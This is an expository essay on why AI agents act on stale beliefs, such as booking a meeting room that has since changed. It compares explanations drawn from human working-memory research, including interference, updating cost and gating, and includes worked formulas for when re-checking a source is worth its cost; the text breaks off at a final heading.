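# Why AI agents act on outdated beliefs: explanations from research on human memory updating, tested against agent benchmarks

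## What a stale belief is and how an agent comes to hold one

A stale belief is one that was true when it was formed, has since become false because the world changed, and still guides action. People often hold such beliefs, for example when they drive to a shop that closed last month. AI agents hold them too, and may act on them before anyone can object. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, describe an agent whose user asks it to repay a friend for dinner. The agent looks up the friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account, sends the money and saves the account in its notes. Later the number passes to a different contact. When the user asks again, the agent relies on its note, skips the look-up and pays the wrong person.

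Three of the proposed explanations for such failures come from research on how people update their memories. A fourth is based only on the length of the task. Comparing them requires knowing how an agent works, and in particular where its beliefs about the world come from.

### The loop and the record

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model only takes in and produces text. Separate software, called the harness, runs the tools and selects the text the model receives at each step, which is called the context.

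*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model outputs either a final reply or a tool call, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of calls. The requests are stateless, meaning that they rely on nothing stored from earlier requests, so each one must include any information about the task so far that the model is to use.

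Codex also leaves earlier text unchanged where it can, so that the server can reuse computation it has already done on that text. If the working folder changes during a session, the harness appends a new message in the same format instead of correcting the old line that names the folder. The context then names both folders, and the model has to work out from their order which one applies.

Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. When the history nears that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic also describes deleting old tool results and having the agent write notes to a file that it reads later. None of these methods reliably removes an outdated value. A summary may keep the value without showing when the agent read it, and deleting a tool result doesn't remove plans the agent has already based on it.

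An agent usually has only a history of its actions and observations, with no separate record of the current state of its environment. The environment keeps that state itself. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, the environment stores the bookings and cancellations of a travel task or the ledger of a finance task, and the agent sees only what its tools return. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) describe the common pattern, ReAct, in which the harness appends every action and observation to one record and the model infers the current state from that record each time it chooses an action. Memory systems that select or compress the history do not change this much. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Memory* that these systems still produce "a transformed record of historical evidence" and no estimate of the current world.

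Part of the reason is probably convenience. A list of events suits any task, while a table of current values requires someone to decide which values to track. The exceptions are mostly in research. Luo and colleagues built a system that keeps an explicit list of objects, their conditions and their relations, and revises it after every observation. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) presents a method that trains one module to write down beliefs with a stated degree of confidence and another to act on them.

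### What the belief ought to be

The theory of acting in a world one cannot fully see is older than language models. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, gave a standard account of it. The agent has no direct access to the true state of the world. It keeps a belief state instead, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in, and it recomputes those probabilities at every step from the previous belief, the last action and the new observation:

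$$b_t(s') \;\propto\; O(s', a_{t-1}, o_t)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a_{t-1}, s')\; b_{t-1}(s)$$

Here $b_{t-1}(s)$ is the probability the agent gave to state $s$ one step earlier. $T$ is the chance that the world moves from $s$ to $s'$ when the agent takes action $a_{t-1}$, and $O$ is the chance of seeing $o_t$ if the world is now in $s'$. The sign $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Once the agent has computed this belief state, further detail about past actions or observations would tell it nothing more about the present. Most language-model agents instead keep the whole history and have no belief state.

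The term $T$ covers changes that the agent did not cause. Suppose an agent reads in a calendar that a meeting is in Room 4, and assume for illustration a 2% chance at each step that somebody permanently moves the meeting. The agent then spends twenty steps on other work and sees nothing that bears on the room. Its confidence in Room 4 should have dropped to $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, even though nothing has contradicted the calendar reading. At some point it becomes worthwhile to check the calendar again, just as Kaelbling and colleagues expect a lost agent to stop and read a map.

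No component of a ReAct-style agent carries out this calculation. The words "Room 4" look the same at step 23 as they did at step 3. A capable model may still infer from the text that an old reading deserves less trust, but it has to do so unprompted.

Researchers mostly use "belief" in a thin sense, to mean whatever the agent assumes in its answers and actions, without settling whether such a system really has beliefs. Wang and colleagues measure belief in this sense by adding a yes-or-no question about the environment to the agent's history. They then compare how strongly the model leans towards each answer, after subtracting the lean it shows with no history.

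### Room 4 and Room 7

In the calendar case, an agent reads at step 3 that Thursday's design review is in Room 4. It collects the attendees' addresses and drafts an agenda. At step 12 a colleague moves the review to Room 7. At step 21 the agent sends an invitation for Room 4.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents in software that changes while they work, counts a belief as stale only if the agent received the old value before the change. If the colleague had moved the meeting at step 2, the agent would have read "Room 7", and an invitation for Room 4 would be a different kind of error.

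Updating can fail at three steps here. First, the agent may not notice the change, because it never reopens the calendar and receives no message about the room. Second, it may notice the change but not revise its belief. It rereads the calendar at step 18, so "Room 7" is in its context, but it would still answer "Room 4" if asked where the review was. Third, it may revise the belief but not use it. It would answer "Room 7" if asked, but it sends the invitation with "Room 4", copied from its own earlier draft.

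Kadu and colleagues divide the first step into three events that can be hard to tell apart in a log: the application served the page, the page reached the model, and the model understood it. Researchers can check the first two from records. If the harness cut off the part of the page with the new room, then the harness, not the model, caused the agent to miss it.

The later steps are even harder to tell apart, because a failure at any of them produces the same wrong invitation. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents' long-term memory, gives a model three kinds of request after a change. The first asks directly whether the old state still holds. The second assumes that it does, as in a request to reserve a projector "for the review in Room 4". The third mentions neither state, but a good response depends on the new one. These requests match the three steps only loosely.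 A wrong answer to the first could come from a failure to notice the change or a failure to revise the belief, and the other two both concern how the belief is used. Reading transcripts afterwards does not reliably show which step failed either. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges could often agree on whether an agent had acted on outdated state, but hardly at all on how it had come to do so.

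### Four kinds of change

How hard each step is depends on how the change comes about and what the agent gets to see of it.

| Kind of change | How the review comes to be in Room 7 | What reaches the agent's context |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by the agent | The agent moves the booking itself, earlier in the task | Its own tool call and the calendar's reply |
| Announced | A colleague moves it and the calendar sends a notice | A message that names the new room |
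| Silent | A colleague moves it and no notice goes out | Nothing, unless the agent reads the calendar again |
| Implied by other news | A colleague moves it because of a leak | A message that builders have closed Room 4 until Friday |

Changes that the agent causes ought to be the easiest, because the agent knows what it did. But an action can fail, and the reply can leave this open. In *AGIBenchmark* a hidden setting decides whether a given operation took effect, so an agent that simply assumes success may end up with a false belief about its own work. (Such a belief was never true, and so it is not stale in the strict sense. The stale belief is the one an agent keeps when its action has worked and it carries on as though nothing had happened.)

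An agent cannot detect a silent change by reading its context, because the new value is not there. Ren and Zhang point out that most systems for maintaining an agent's memory wait for a trigger such as a new document, a version number or a correction from the user. Without a trigger, the agent can discover the change only by checking the source again. Whether a change is silent or announced depends partly on the designer. In one of the tasks built by Kadu and colleagues, a clinic changes a session's location after the agent has seen the original one. The change is the same in every version, and the experimenters vary only what the agent sees before it confirms the booking: no extra information, a reminder with a link to the source, or the current location.

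An agent also needs general knowledge to recognize implied changes. Chao and colleagues distinguish two forms. In the first, the old and new statements concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In the second, a change in one attribute affects another. If a user who cycles to work reports a broken leg, an assistant that later plans the week's commute has to infer that the user can't cycle, even though the conversation never says so.

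### Neighbouring errors

An agent that invites people to a Room 12 that has never existed has made the room up. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations in agents as fictitious or erroneous operations that often arise spontaneously within the agent's own processing. That description is broad enough to include some stale beliefs, so it blurs a useful distinction between outdated and invented information. The agent got Room 4 from the calendar, which it read correctly.

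A failure to find information is also different from a stale belief. The agent searches for the room and finds nothing, or finds the entry for another meeting. Authors draw the line between the two in different places, however. Fan and colleagues use "state drift" only when the relevant fact is already in the context and the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it. This excludes silent changes, which are what Ren and Zhang study. A definition that includes silent changes is better for comparing the four explanations, because one of them is about agents that never check whether a fact has changed.

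Outdated training knowledge is the closest thing to a stale belief. A language model learns facts up to some date, and some of them later stop being true. But these facts are stored in the model's weights, whereas a stale belief is stored in what the agent has read or written. If we delete the calendar reading and everything the agent wrote based on it, the agent no longer has a belief about the room. A model that learned in training who the prime minister was will still give that name after the person leaves office, even with an empty context.

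A belief can also be wrong from the start, which logicians distinguish from a belief made outdated by a change in the world. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) uses "revision" for taking in new information about a world that has stayed the same, and "update" for bringing beliefs into line with a world that has changed. If the calendar entry "Room 4" had been a typing error, the correction to "Room 7" would show that "Room 4" was never true. If the meeting moved instead, each reading was correct when it was taken. An agent can't choose between them by asking which source is more reliable, because both came from the same calendar, so it has to go by when each reading was taken.

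### Terms from memory research

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person holds ready for use in a current task. Its capacity is severely limited, and its contents need constant replacement. *Removing information from working memory with a delay* (Dames, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this updating as two processes: removing outdated content and encoding new content in its place. A harness that only appends text adds new content without removing what is outdated.

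Proactive interference occurs when earlier learning disrupts recall of something learned later, and retroactive interference is the reverse. *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* describes a common way to measure both, using two lists of word pairs. A person learns "knee–bone" and then "knee–bend". Proactive interference is the extra difficulty of recalling "bend" compared with a pair whose first word was new, and retroactive interference is the extra difficulty of recalling "bone". An agent that has read both room numbers and answers with the earlier one, "Room 4", seems to show proactive interference.

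A situation model is a reader's or observer's mental representation of a situation, as distinct from the words used to describe it. *Training Inference Making Skills Using a Situation Model Approach Improves Reading Comprehension* places it above two other levels, one for the exact wording and one for the meaning of the words and clauses. For example, someone with a situation model of Thursday's review who hears that it will be in Room 7 will also send the projector there, even though nobody mentioned the projector.

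According to the first of the four explanations, interference, the old value remains in the context and competes with the new one, so the agent sometimes uses "Room 4" even after reading "Room 7". According to the updating-cost explanation, checking and replacing a value takes effort, so agents keep using the value they have unless something prompts them to look again. According to the situation-model explanation, agents keep a record of what they have read and done but don't build a representation of the current situation, so learning a new fact doesn't change their other beliefs that depend on it. The long-task explanation doesn't involve beliefs. Each step carries some chance of error, so errors accumulate over a long task, and using the wrong room is one of them.

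## The interference explanation: old values compete with new ones

An agent that has read both "Room 4" and "Room 7" has two possible answers to one question. In memory research, a cue is whatever prompts a person to retrieve something, and here both rooms share the cue "the room for Thursday's review". If the interference explanation is right, that cue brings up both rooms every time the agent needs to know where the review is.

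### Forgetting that builds up over trials

In 1959 Peterson and Peterson published a task that seemed to show memories fading within seconds. People saw three letters, counted backwards in threes, which made it hard to rehearse the letters, and then tried to recall them. The longer they counted, the less they recalled. When Keppel and Underwood used the same task in 1962, they found little or no forgetting on the first trial, however long people waited, but forgetting appeared on later trials (reported in Berman, Jonides and Lewis, 2009). In one of Keppel and Underwood's experiments, recall at the longer delays levelled off at 99% on the first trial and 58% on the third.

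If the letters simply faded, they should have faded on the first trial as well. But by the third trial, people had two earlier sets of letters in memory. Counting also requires memory, and Berman and colleagues think the numbers probably interfere with the letters too. However, people also counted on the first trial, so counting can't explain why recall got worse from one trial to the next.

Wickens, Born and Allen then showed that interference depends on how similar the items are. They gave people several trials with one kind of material, such as letters, and then switched to another, such as digits. Recall declined over the first trials and recovered after the switch, which psychologists call release from proactive interference. Tiredness can't have caused the decline, since people were even further into the session when they recovered. People may also forget because their surroundings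 and state of mind change between learning and test. Malmberg, Criss and colleagues (2012) argue from their own experiment that these changes can't be the only cause, and that interference comes from what people have stored about the material itself.

### Keeping track of things that change

Yntema and Mueser introduced a task in 1960 that is much closer to an agent's work than these experiments, in which the earlier letters were never an outdated version of the new ones. People receive a stream of updates, each giving the new value of some attribute of an object, and the experimenter occasionally asks for a current value. *Memory for Continually Changing Information* (Schoppek, 2000) reports that Yntema and Mueser's participants did worse when they followed one attribute of many objects than when they followed many attributes of one object. That could have been because the values were all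 of the same kind or because there were more objects.

Venturino separated these two possibilities in 1997. One hundred people memorized changing facts about up to six fire engines, such as the number of firefighters on board. A new value arrived every seven seconds, and each block contained 75 to 105 updates and 15 questions. Whether the values belonged to the same attribute accounted for 15% of the variation in performance, while the number of objects accounted for only 1%. Tracking more values also hurt performance much more when they all belonged to the same attribute.

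People gave the previous value in 44% of their wrong answers. Each attribute had six possible values, so someone guessing evenly among the five wrong ones would have chosen the previous value only about 20% of the time. People also gave the previous value faster than other wrong answers, in 4.58 seconds on average compared with 5.30, as one would expect if they were remembering it rather than guessing.

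Schoppek built a mathematical model of these results. Suppose a person tracks $n$ values and each update changes one of them at random. The chance that a value is still current depends on $i$, its place in the sequence counting back from the latest update:

$$q_i = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{i-1}$$

The latest value ($i = 1$) is always current. The value that arrived fourth from last has a 12.5% chance of being current when there are two values to track, and a 58% chance when there are six. The model also assumes that every update leaves its own memory trace, that traces become harder to retrieve with age, and that values of the same attribute make one another harder to retrieve. The model accounted for 89% of the variation between conditions, and a version with interference but no ageing still accounted for 77%.

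However, the competing values in this model are the current values of other fire engines. The model's success is evidence that similar values interfere with each other, but we have to rely on Venturino's count of errors for the effect of outdated values. An agent sending an invitation could likewise give the room of another meeting or the old room of the right one, and only the second mistake is a stale belief.

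Yntema later drew practical rules from such experiments for designing operators' displays. No two variables should share possible states, and no variable should change more often than necessary. A shared office calendar breaks both rules, because its meetings all use the same set of numbered rooms and colleagues can move any meeting at any time.

### How people get rid of old values

People usually keep up with a changing world, perhaps partly because they forget. In *Managing Attention by Preparing to Forget*, Altmann and Gray give the example of someone who struggles to find their car at the end of the day because they remember where they parked on other days. If those older memories had faded, they would compete less with the memory of where they parked today.

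In an experiment by Altmann and Gray, people saw strings such as "222222" and either counted the characters or judged the size of the digit. A word on the screen gave the current rule and then disappeared for the next 7 to 13 strings. Responses became slightly slower and less accurate during each run. Altmann and Gray argue that this gradual forgetting is useful, because the current rule has already begun to fade when the next one arrives. Forgetting helps only if people first make each new rule strong enough to remain their most active memory while it fades. In their model, this takes about one second, and they measured 974 milliseconds. Text in an agent's context doesn't fade this way, so an old value competes at full strength unless the agent's model gives more weight to recent text.

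Old values can remain in human memory after new ones replace them. Oberauer and Vockenberg (2009), in *Updating of working memory*, asked people to remember several letters or patterns, each in its own position on a screen, and to replace them with new ones up to 20 times. Sometimes a replaced item came back. People took it in faster if it returned to its old position than if it appeared in a different one, so they must have kept some memory of the binding, or link, between the item and its position. The leftover binding helped here because the old value had become correct again. When the old value is wrong, the same leftover binding could cause an error.

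People can also remove an item on purpose, though it takes time. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2013), in *Removal of Information from Working Memory*, introduced a way to separate removal from the rest of updating. Rey-Mermet, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interference control in working memory*, used a version in which a person remembers three items, each shown in its own frame. One frame turns red to warn that its item is about to change, and the new item appears either 0.2 or 1.5 seconds later. The person presses a key after taking it in. In earlier studies with this method, people pressed the key sooner after the longer warning, probably because they had used the warning to remove the old item and only had to take in the new one.

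Rey-Mermet and colleagues tested 110 students and found no relation between how well they removed old items from memory and how well they ignored distractions on any of the tests. They suggest that removal is a separate process, in which a person undoes the link between an item and its context. If something similar holds for language models, a model that is good at ignoring irrelevant text may still be poor at discarding text that used to be relevant.

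### Early and late removal

How well removal works depends on when people learn that an item is no longer needed. Dames and colleagues describe four experiments, published by Dames and Oberauer in 2022, in which people saw six words one at a time. Immediately after each word, a signal told them whether to remember it or forget it, and roughly half the words were to be forgotten. People remembered the remaining words as well as if they had never seen the discarded ones. The experimenters occasionally tested the discarded words too, and people did much worse on those.

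Dames and colleagues then ran two experiments, with 219 and 241 people, in which participants saw six words in six boxes and learned only afterwards which words they could forget. They recognized the discarded words as easily as the others but were much worse at remembering which box each had been in. They had apparently kept the word but weakened its link to its place. This would be enough for an agent that has to forget an outdated room, because remembering that "Room 4" appeared somewhere does no harm if the agent no longer connects it with Thursday's review.

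However, late removal didn't improve memory for the remaining words. The first experiment seemed to show a benefit, but on trials where people could forget more words, they also had fewer new ones to take in. The second experiment added trials on which people kept all six words. Compared with those trials, discarding three words didn't improve memory for the rest.

One explanation, from interference theories, is that a person has to recall the old item to undo a link. If they recall it inaccurately, they may weaken the wrong link and leave part of the old one in place. Theories that treat memory as a limited resource can also explain the result, because capacity freed after the words have disappeared can't add detail about the words that remain. The predictions of the two accounts differ more clearly after several replacements. If traces of the old items remain, people should remember an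 updated set less well than a set of the same size that never changed. Dames and colleagues found this difference, but they point out that it could have other causes.

An agent nearly always gets the correction late, because it does other work between reading "Room 4" and learning that the room has changed.

### How often old values win

*Working memory is updated by reallocation of resources* (Taylor, Tomić and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that people update well. Participants memorized the colours of three discs. A new disc then appeared where one of them had been, and participants later used a colour wheel to pick the colour they remembered at a given location. On most trials, they remembered a changed colour as precisely as one that had stayed the same. They had moved the memory capacity used for the old colour to the new one. This transfer may have been only partial when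 all three colours changed at once.

People reported the old colour on 3.5% of the relevant trials when one disc changed and on 6.0% when all three did. Earlier research had found that removing an item takes around half a second, much longer than storing one, so Taylor and colleagues also gave people more time before the question. The extra time didn't help. The error rate was zero after a one-second delay, 5.6% after two seconds and 6.9% after four. These experiments were small, with 12 participants each, and the 3.5% represents just ten trials.

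These errors don't have to come from competition either. Taylor and colleagues note that a person who wasn't paying attention when the second set appeared would never have stored the new colour, and would also report the old one. The same explanation could apply to an agent's invitation for Room 4.

In *Changes to information in working memory depend on distinct removal operations*, Kim, Smolker and colleagues (2020) used brain imaging to look for traces of old items that people might not report. Fifty people saw a picture of a face, a fruit or a scene, then followed one of four instructions: keep the picture in mind, replace it with the thought of another picture, clear the mind of all thoughts, or suppress that picture. Brain activity related to the original picture fell fastest and furthest when people replaced it.

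The researchers then examined brain activity in response to the next picture each person saw. This activity was less distinctive when the picture belonged to the same category as the earlier one, such as a second face, than when it came from a different category. Kim and colleagues treat this as a sign of proactive interference. The effect was similar whether people had kept, replaced or cleared the earlier picture, and it disappeared only when they had suppressed that picture. In a separate test with 208 people, participants were also slower to recognize pictures they had suppressed.

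So a person can shift attention to something new while the old item stays in memory and keeps interfering. The experiment differs from the calendar case, though, because "replacing" a face meant thinking of an unrelated picture, whereas Room 7 is a new value for the same thing as Room 4. The researchers also measured interference in patterns of brain activity, which doesn't show how often a person would give a wrong answer.

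People may work harder to remove an item from memory when it is likely to interfere. In *The Influence of Active Removal from Working Memory on Serial Dependence*, Shan and Postle (2022) showed people two striped patches, told them that one no longer mattered, and then showed a third. On the next trial, people reported the angle of a new patch. If the third patch had appeared in an unused location, their reports shifted towards the discarded patch's angle, as often happens with recent items in such tasks. If it had appeared in the discarded patch's location, their reports shifted away from that angle, which Shan and Postle interpret as a sign of active removal. The evidence is limited because their planned online replication produced unusable data and only a follow-up in the laboratory gave the expected result.

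They are more confident that active removal of old items is not routine, or at least not effective. They base this on the long history of research on proactive interference. For example, when people have to say whether a letter was in the set they have just seen, they are slower and less accurate if the letter was not in that set but was in the one before.

### What interference would look like in an agent

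People can let old values fade or unlink them from their context, but a harness that only appends text does neither, so the model has to favour the newer value every time it needs to know the room. Interference could explain errors after the agent is told of a change, makes the change itself, or discovers it by rereading the calendar. It can't explain errors after a silent change, because the agent then has only the old value.

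A simple choice rule shows what follows if the values really do compete. Give each of $k$ earlier values a weight of 1 and the current value a weight of $w$, and suppose the model picks a value in proportion to its weight:

$$P(\text{current value}) = \frac{w}{w + k}$$

If the current value has nine times the weight of each earlier one, the model is right 90% of the time after one change, 75% after three and 50% after nine. In a real model the weights would probably vary with how recently and how often each value appeared.

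If interference is the cause, most errors should be old values. The agent should send people to Room 4 much more often than to a room that never existed. But an agent that failed to take in the last update would also name an old room, so meetings that have moved several times are more informative. An agent that missed only the last move would name the room used just before that move, whereas interference should sometimes make the agent name even older rooms.

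Errors should also rise with the number of earlier values, even if the text stays the same length. Suppose the review moves once in one record and nine times in another, and the experimenter pads the first with unrelated text until both are equally long. The padding doesn't increase $k$, so the agent should do worse with the second record. If only length matters, it should do equally well with both. Researchers have since run tests of this kind on language models. We can't tell from the human experiments how steeply errors should rise, and the rise could level off after a few changes.

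Finally, replacing the old values with neutral text of the same length should reduce errors. The replacement has to include the agent's own copies, such as the "Room 4" in its draft agenda, because these can compete with the new value just as the original calendar entry does. Telling the agent to ignore Room 4 would be a weaker test, because the old value would stay in the context and the instruction would repeat it.

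## The updating-cost explanation: agents do not check whether anything has changed

An agent that never reopens the calendar after the colleague moves the review has only its earlier reading, "Room 4". According to the updating-cost explanation, outdated beliefs usually lead to errors in this way, because the agent never sees the information that would correct them. Updating is a separate act from remembering and needs a trigger, so an agent could perfectly remember what it read and still be wrong.

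Unlike the interference explanation, this one covers changes the agent isn't told about, and it doesn't require any fault in how the model handles text. Checking again takes time and usually turns up nothing new, so an agent that rarely checks may be behaving sensibly. The claims about updating come from experiments on people, mostly with letters and digits.

### Updating as a separate process

In *Memory updating in working memory*, Morris and Jones (1990) gave people a running memory task, in which they see a list of unknown length and then recall its last few items in order. Each time the list continues, they have to drop the oldest item they are holding and add the newest. Morris and Jones disrupted rehearsal by playing irrelevant speech or having people keep repeating an irrelevant word. Both disruptions made recall worse, and so did updating, but updating did no more harm when rehearsal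 was disrupted than when it wasn't.

If updating relied on rehearsal, disrupting rehearsal should have made each update harder, but it did not. Morris and Jones concluded that people hold the items in memory with one mechanism and update them with another, which is part of the general control system psychologists call the central executive.

Ecker and colleagues summarize their 2010 study, which divided updating into retrieval, transformation and substitution. Suppose an agent reads that the review has moved three doors along from its old room. It has to retrieve "Room 4", transform it into "Room 7", and substitute the new room for the old one. If the message says "Room 7", the agent only has to make the substitution. People's general working-memory capacity was related to their performance at retrieval and transformation, but not at substitution. Ecker and colleagues therefore regard substitution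 as the only part specific to updating. Frischkorn (2020) likewise found that updating was unrelated to both working-memory capacity and reasoning ability. If language models are similar, a longer context or stronger reasoning won't by itself make an agent better at replacing old values.

Some old values are also harder to replace than others. Artuso and Palladino (2019), in *Long-term memory effects on working memory updating development*, asked 89 children aged 7 to 10 to remember three letters and then replace one of them. The children took longer when the replacement broke up a pair that is common in Italian, such as C and H, than when it broke up a rare pair.

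### What it costs to change one item

The running memory task measures whether people updated correctly, but not how long they took. Kessler and Meiran (2008) measured the time directly in *Two Dissociable Updating Processes in Working Memory*. People saw one, two or three digits, each in its own frame, and pressed a key once they had memorized them. In the next display, none, some or all of the digits had changed. Every display had a 10% chance of being the last, so people couldn't save effort by waiting until the end to update. After the last display, they typed in the final digits.

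Participants got all the final digits right in 97% to 99% of the sequences, so updating took time but hardly affected accuracy. With three digits in memory, each additional digit that changed added about the same amount of time. Kessler and Meiran call this local updating. But changing a single digit also took longer when people held more digits in memory, even though the others stayed the same. Kessler and Meiran attribute this to global updating, in which people bind the whole set together again after any change.

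To test whether people just needed longer to find the change in a larger set, Kessler and Meiran showed only the new digits, with an asterisk in place of each unchanged digit. People still took longer with larger sets. They were also faster at replacing all three digits than at replacing one or two, which would not happen if updating time simply rose with the number of digits changed. Kessler and Meiran think that people have to take the old set apart before they can change some of it, but can discard the whole set when every digit changes.

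These experiments had only 12 to 18 participants each, but Ecker and colleagues found a similar pattern with 69. People took 1.26 seconds on average to replace one of three letters, 1.44 seconds to replace two, and 1.23 seconds to replace all three.

Part of the delay may come from switching between keeping items and replacing them. *The Role of Working Memory Gating in Task Switching* describes an experiment by Kessler and Oberauer in which people kept track of four letters. According to their model, people scan the letters in reading order and switch whenever they pass from an unchanged letter to a changed one, or back. Psychologists describe these switches as opening and closing a gate to working memory.

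### The reference-back task

Rac-Lubashevsky and Kessler, in *Dissociating working memory updating and automatic updating* (2016), presented a way to measure the opening and closing of this gate separately. On each trial, a person sees an X or an O in a red or blue frame and says whether it matches the letter in the most recent earlier red frame. The person must also remember the new letter for later comparisons if its frame is red, or keep the old one if its frame is blue.

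| Trial | Frame and letter | Correct answer | Letter to hold afterwards | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red X | None | X | Opens |
| 2 | Red O | Different | O | Stays open |
| 3 | Blue X | Different | O | Closes |
| 4 | Blue X | Different | O | Stays closed |
| 5 | Red X | Different | X | Opens |

The time it takes to open the gate is the extra time people need on trials like the fifth, where a red frame follows a blue one, compared with trials like the second, where red follows red. The time it takes to close it is the difference between trials like the third and trials like the fourth. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* (Kessler and Verschooren, 2025) lists the results of two studies that Rac-Lubashevsky and Kessler published in 2016. Opening the gate added 93 milliseconds in one study and 106 in the other, while closing it added 143 and 189.

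Response times in *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI*, a brain-imaging study, let us estimate how long the replacement itself takes. When one red frame followed another, people took 0.751 seconds to answer "same" and 0.957 seconds to answer "different", a gap of 0.206 seconds. Part of this gap arises because people are slower to answer "different" even when they don't have to store a letter. When one blue frame followed another, which required no storing, the gap was 0.085 seconds. That leaves about 0.12 seconds for replacing the letter.

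Kessler and Verschooren tested 20 students and then another 39, and found that closing the gate took longer than opening it after a one-second pause between trials, but not after a four-second pause. They think the letter on a blue trial enters memory anyway, because people have to attend to it to answer, and that removing it takes up to a second. If the next trial comes sooner and shows the same letter in another blue frame, as on trial 4 in the table, the leftover letter speeds up the answer, which makes trial 3 look slow by comparison.

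Updating doesn't always slow people down. Kessler and Verschooren describe an earlier experiment in which people holding only one letter in memory responded faster to letters they had to remember than to letters they could ignore. The result reversed when they had to remember which of two letters belonged on the left and which on the right. So people may take in a single item just by attending to it, but they need extra time to change which item goes with which place. An agent that books meetings has to do the harder kind of updating, because it must keep track of which room goes with which meeting.

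### What opens the gate

A theory of gating has to explain what controls the gate. *Making working memory work* (O'Reilly and Frank, 2006) proposes a mechanism that learns to control it, so the theory does not have to assume a controller that already knows what matters. In the model, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, holds information, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, control the gate. The gate is normally closed because cells in the basal ganglia constantly inhibit the connection that would bring new information into the prefrontal cortex. When other cells, called Go neurons, fire, they briefly lift this inhibition and let new information in. The model has many such gates, so one item can change while the others stay the same.

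The Go neurons have to learn when to fire, which is difficult because the reward for storing an item comes only later. O'Reilly and Frank tested the model on a task called 1-2-AX, which presents a stream of digits and letters. The target is an A followed by an X if the last digit was 1, or a B followed by a Y if it was 2. The model has to hold the digit in memory while repeatedly replacing the letters. One part of the model learns which stored items tend to lead to reward. As soon as such an item enters memory, that part sends a signal, which in the brain would be a burst of dopamine. The signal makes the Go neurons more likely to fire for that kind of item in future.

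If the gate opens too easily, a passing letter overwrites the digit, but if it opens too rarely, the old digit stays in place after a new one appears. Psychologists call this a trade-off between flexibility and stability. An agent that reads a message about Room 9 faces the same trade-off, because it should change the room for Thursday's review only if the message is about that meeting.

If a gate is learned, it also depends on what the learner has experienced. Suppose a language model learns from reward on tasks where nothing changes unless the model changes it. Re-reading a source would take extra steps without increasing its reward, so the model would learn not to do it. It might then also fail to re-read a shared calendar, which other people can change.

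The evidence that the human gate is closed by default is weaker. If it were, closing the gate should be easier than opening it, but closing was not reliably easier in any of the studies that Kessler and Verschooren list. Rac-Lubashevsky, Slagter and Kessler (2017), in *Tracking Real-Time Changes in Working Memory Updating and Gating*, looked for further evidence in how often people blink, which is thought to reflect dopamine activity. They showed each coloured frame for four seconds before its letter appeared. People blinked more as soon as they saw the frame when they had to switch from updating to keeping, but only once they saw the letter when they had to switch from keeping to updating.

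Rac-Lubashevsky and colleagues suggest that people wait to see whether the letter is new before they open the gate to working memory. Blinks are an indirect measure, but if the suggestion is right, a warning that something may have changed is less likely to trigger an update than the new value itself.

### When re-checking is worth its cost

In all of these experiments, the new value appears on the screen, so people have to replace what they remember but never have to look for the change. Kessler and Meiran say that updating can begin only once a person recognizes that something relevant has changed, which requires constant monitoring. They note that they didn't test this recognition step. The experiments support the claim that updating is a separate act with a cost, but we can't infer from them how often people or agents will look for changes.

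The harness adds every tool result to an agent's context automatically, so the agent doesn't have the delay of a tenth of a second that people have when they open the gate to working memory. But fetching the result requires a tool call, which takes time and money and adds text to the context. We can treat re-checking as a decision about whether that call is worth making.

Suppose that changes arrive at random at an average rate $h$. The chance that at least one has occurred within time $t$ of a reading is

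$$P(\text{stale}) = 1 - e^{-ht}$$

If acting on an outdated value costs $L$ and checking costs $C$, checking pays when

$$\left(1 - e^{-ht}\right) L > C$$

Suppose the room changes once a day on average, sending people to the wrong room carries a penalty of 50, and opening the calendar carries a penalty of 1.

| Time since the reading | Chance that it is stale | Expected loss without a check | Does a check pay? |
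|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 0.35 | No |
| 29 minutes | 2% | 1 | Break-even |
| 2 hours | 8% | 4 | Yes |
| 1 day | 63% | 32 | Yes |

An agent that sends the invitation ten minutes after looking up the room is right not to check again. In about one in 145 such cases, it will send people to the wrong room, which will look careless to anyone who sees only that case. A benchmark in which the value always changes would make a sensible policy look bad, so a fair test also needs cases in which nothing has changed and a penalty for unnecessary checks.

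The break-even time depends heavily on the rate of change and the size of the loss. It is

$$t^* = -\frac{1}{h}\ln\left(1 - \frac{C}{L}\right)$$

If the room changed only once a week, the agent could wait about 3.4 hours before a check was worthwhile. At the original rate of change, if the loss were 500 instead of 50, as it might be for a payment to the wrong person, the agent should check after about three minutes.

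An agent therefore needs to know roughly how much time has passed. The number of steps is a poor guide, because twenty tool calls might take two minutes, or two days if the user goes away in between. Unless the harness includes timestamps in the context, the model may have no way to tell these cases apart.

The agent also needs an estimate of how quickly things change. Suppose it assumes that rooms change weekly when they change daily. It will trust a reading for 3.4 hours, by which time the chance that the reading is stale has risen to 13% and the expected loss to 6.6. General knowledge can help with the estimate, such as knowing that meeting rooms often change but dates of birth don't. The calendar can also help if it shows that colleagues have already moved the review twice this week.

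The formula assumes that changes arrive at a constant rate, but real rates vary. Meetings, for example, probably move more often as their date approaches. The formula also assumes that the agent acts immediately after checking. If the agent checks the calendar and then spends two hours on other work, its information is two hours old when it sends the invitation.

### What agents should do if this explanation is right

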